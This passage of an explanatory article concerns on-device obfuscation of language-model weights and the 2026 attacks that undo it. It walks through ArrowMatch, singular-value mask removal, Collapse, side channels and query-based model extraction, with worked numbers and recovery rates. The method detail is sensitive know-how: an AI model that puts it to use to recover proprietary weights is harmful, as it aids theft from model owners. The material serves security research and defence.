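Step 4 must take little computation, which limits how the weights can be disguised. Adding a random number to every weight would be very secure, but to correct the result, the trusted environment would have to multiply *X* by the whole table of random numbers. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes as much work as calculating the layer directly, so there would be no reason to use the graphics processor. Reordering and rescaling take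 far less work to undo, and most published designs relied on them.

### Matching the disguised weights to a public model

Developers usually start with a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Wang and colleagues realised that a thief can therefore compare the disguised weights with those of the public model.

In the small network, each hidden unit has a list of two incoming weights. The private lists are (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the disguised ones are (6, −2) and (10, 20). Suppose the developer started from a public model with the lists (1.1, 1.9) and (2.9, −1.1). Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

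| Disguised list | Compared with (1.1, 1.9) | Compared with (2.9, −1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, −2) | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| (10, 20) | 0.998 | 0.10 |

If each list is drawn as an arrow, swapping moves the arrows and scaling changes their length, but neither changes their direction. The thief can therefore see at once which list belongs where. With 768 lists, he needs about 590,000 comparisons and doesn't have to try the enormous number of possible orders.

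The thief then shrinks each arrow to the length of its public partner. This turns (6, −2) into about (2.94, −0.98), which is close to the private (3, −1). Each arrow keeps its private direction, including any change the owner's training made to the public version. Finally, the thief corrects the remaining errors in length by training the model on a small set of examples, which he collects by querying the original model. Wang and colleagues used less than 1% as many examples as the owner had.

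In real models, fine-tuning changed the directions even less than in this example. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, a list's correct public partner was 0.0006 away on average, and the next closest list was 0.80 away. The attack, ArrowMatch, put at least 99.98% of the lists back in the right place. It raised the accuracy of the stolen image classifier from 5.4% to 89.9%. A thief who ignored the disguised weights and trained the public model on the same few examples reached only 44.1% accuracy.

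ArrowMatch worked about equally well against all five disguises the team tested. One design involved training the private model to be unlike the public one. This helped only a little, because moving the private model's weights too far from the public model's also reduced its accuracy.

The attack requires a related public model to compare with the disguised one. If a company trains its own model from scratch and never releases an earlier version, the thief has no such model. Wang and colleagues accept that simple disguises may still be viable in that case. Most app developers can't afford to train from scratch, so they are more exposed to the attack.

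### A shared mask and how to remove it

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. It combines many of the private lists into a single mask, *v*, and replaces each list *w* with

*pw* + *qv*,

where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ from list to list. It then shuffles the lists as before. To correct the results, the trusted environment has to multiply the input by only one extra list, *v*, and subtract the right multiple for each hidden unit.

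This increased the running time by nearly half compared with a split model whose weights were not disguised. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds instead of 4.3, still much faster than the 23.3 seconds it took inside SGX. ArrowMatch's accuracy on the image classifier fell to 55.2%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, it did on average only 10% better than a thief without access to the private weights.

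*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke ArrowCloak after about a year by exploiting the fact that every list has the same mask. Suppose the private lists are (1, 2, 3) and (3, −1, 2), and the mask is (0, 0, 1). Adding 40 times the mask to the first list and subtracting 25 times the mask from the second gives (1, 2, 43) and (3, −1, −23). One arrow now points almost straight up and the other almost straight down, so comparing their directions with those of the public model is unreliable. But a thief who has both masked lists can see that they differ mainly in the third number. If he ignores that number everywhere, he can still match (1, 2) and (3, −1) to the public model.

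A real mask affects all the numbers at once, but a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can find the direction in which the lists vary most. The attack removes that direction from both models, matches what is left, estimates *p* and *q* for each list, and subtracts the mask. It correctly matched at least 99.92% of the lists in each of six tests. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Unlike ArrowMatch, this attack needs no answers from the original model and no further training.

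Wang and colleagues claimed that ArrowCloak was secure because recovering the weights amounted to solving learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem whose variants appear in recent work on indistinguishability obfuscation. To show that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving LWE, they needed to prove that any method of breaking ArrowCloak also solves LWE. Instead they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like an LWE problem. At best, this shows that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, and leaves open whether there is an easier way. Liu and colleagues also found that the rewritten equation was wrong by a large factor because of a rounding step. In addition, ArrowCloak's random numbers all come from the same model, so they are not independent of each other as LWE requires.

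One possible fix is to use more masks. Liu and colleagues increased the number of masks from 64 to 512 on a language model whose lists have 768 numbers each. The recovered model then agreed with the original on 48.1% of answers, down from 95.5%, although the attack still matched nearly every list correctly. But each mask adds work for the trusted environment. For a table of 768 by 768 weights, correcting for 512 masks takes about 2 × 512 / 768 = 1.3 times as many multiplications as calculating the layer directly.

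### One attack on a whole family of disguises

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published designs, including ArrowCloak, are special cases of one formula:

*W*′ = (*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* *P*.

Here *S* changes a small number of individual weights, *L* adds a few shared masks, *D* rescales the lists and *P* reorders them. Any combination of these four steps, in any order and with any number of repeats, can be rewritten in this form, so an attack on the formula applies to all of them.

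LoRO, one of the seven designs, uses shared masks. Xiong (2025) reported in *LoRO* that the design made a model only 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times slower when everything runs in the trusted environment, and that it could solve model theft "in an efficient and secure manner".

Several of these designs change their secrets periodically so that an attacker can't gather many observations of the same disguise. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, exploits these changes by recording at least four differently disguised versions of the same weights. The private model is the same in all of them, so the attack can align the versions and separate the model from the changing masks. It then compares the result with the public model, as ArrowMatch does, and trains it briefly.

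They tested the attack on ten combinations of model and task. The thief always had the public model and at most 1% as much training data as the owner:

| What else the thief had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak, used as they were | 41.0% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak, after Collapse | 90.3% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO, after Collapse | 90.6% |
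| Undisguised weights | 91.1% |

The disguises made the weights worse than useless to a naive thief but made almost no difference to one who used Collapse. The largest model tested had about 1.5 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. But the attack works on each table of weights separately for most of its steps, so there is no obvious reason a larger model would be safe.

Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise, which blends pairs of lists so that no disguised list corresponds to a single private one. It took about as long to run as ArrowCloak and reduced the attack's average accuracy to 62.2%, roughly what the thief could achieve without the private weights. On one task, however, the thief still reached 67%, compared with 51% without the weights. The team tested the new disguise only against Collapse, which they had designed for the old ones. ArrowCloak had also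 done well against the one attack that its designers tried, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their own disguise is secure in general.

### When the hardware is the weak point

All these designs assume that attackers can't read the secrets held in the trusted environment. An attacker who could read the order, the scales and the masks could undo the disguise with simple arithmetic and wouldn't need a public model. Both 2026 attacks exclude such access because they succeed without it.

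Someone who owns a device can attach equipment to its memory or to the connection between its processors. They can also use side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory use, which reveal something about a calculation without showing the data directly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that used side channels against neural networks inside trusted environments. Countermeasures such as moving data around in memory at random take extra time, and speed was the reason for splitting the model.

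Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that disguises with security guarantees are slow because they use the trusted environment often, while the fast ones are insecure. Another approach is to bring the fast processor inside the protected region, so that the weights need no disguise. *ASGARD* does this for the AI accelerators built into some existing Arm chips and reports almost no loss of speed. Nvidia offers a similar feature on recent server processors. But most customers' devices lack such hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) gives limited availability as one reason why split designs remain mainstream.

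### Weights that stay on a server

A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping the model on its own servers and selling only its answers, as Collberg and his co-authors recommended for ordinary programs in 1997. The people who could still steal the model are intruders who break into the company's systems and employees who already have access to them.

Obfuscation does little against either. The server has to run the model, so it must hold both the disguised weights and whatever undoes the disguise, and an intruder who can copy one can probably copy the other. If the disguise is like the one in the two-layer example, the intruder doesn't even need to undo it. It is more useful to restrict who can read the weights, or to run the model in a trusted environment that includes the graphics processor, especially if the company rents its servers and doesn't want their owner to see the weights.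 Even a trusted environment may not stop an intruder who has taken over the company's own software inside it.

A large model's size also helps protect it. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying the file takes about 22 hours, and someone may notice the theft in that time. Reordering and rescaling the weights doesn't make the file larger, so it doesn't lengthen the delay. This delay doesn't protect a model that runs on a phone, because the thief already has the whole file and can take as long as he likes.

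### Copying a model from its answers

Even perfect obfuscation can't hide what people can learn from queries, so it doesn't prevent model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses its answers to build a copy. The designers of the split systems accept this and aim only to make a model on a customer's device as hard to steal as one on a server.

For a very small network, extraction can be exact. Take one that calculates

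*y* = 3 · relu(*x*) + 100 · relu(*x* − 50).

The inputs 49, 50, 51 and 52 give 147, 150, 253 and 356. The output rises by 3 at each step up to 50 and by 103 after that, so the attacker can work out that a second hidden unit switches on at 50 and adds 100 per step. He can't tell in which order the owner stored the two units or how the owner scaled them, but these details don't affect any output. Reordering and rescaling the units would therefore hide only information the attacker doesn't need.

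Large models have far too many inputs and hidden units for this, so attackers usually collect answers from the original and train another model to imitate them. In one test from the first row of Zhou and colleagues' table, the original was a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and it was right 96.7% of the time. An attacker who trained the same public model on only about 670 examples reached 69.5%. With the stolen weights, the attacker reached 96.7% after the same amount of training.

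An attacker who can send a model more queries should get closer to copying it, and the price of those queries may be all that stops him. The owner can limit the number of queries or watch for customers who send unusually many, but honest customers also need to query the model. An attacker with a stolen phone app may be able to query its model as often as he likes.

Stolen weights give the original model's answers on every input, while even a good imitation is reliable only on inputs like those the attacker tried. If the attacker had tested the small network only on the inputs 0 to 10, he would have seen 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 30, and 3 · relu(*x*) would have fitted every answer. But for an input of 60, this copy gives 180 and the original gives 1,180. The attacker may not know where his copy goes wrong.
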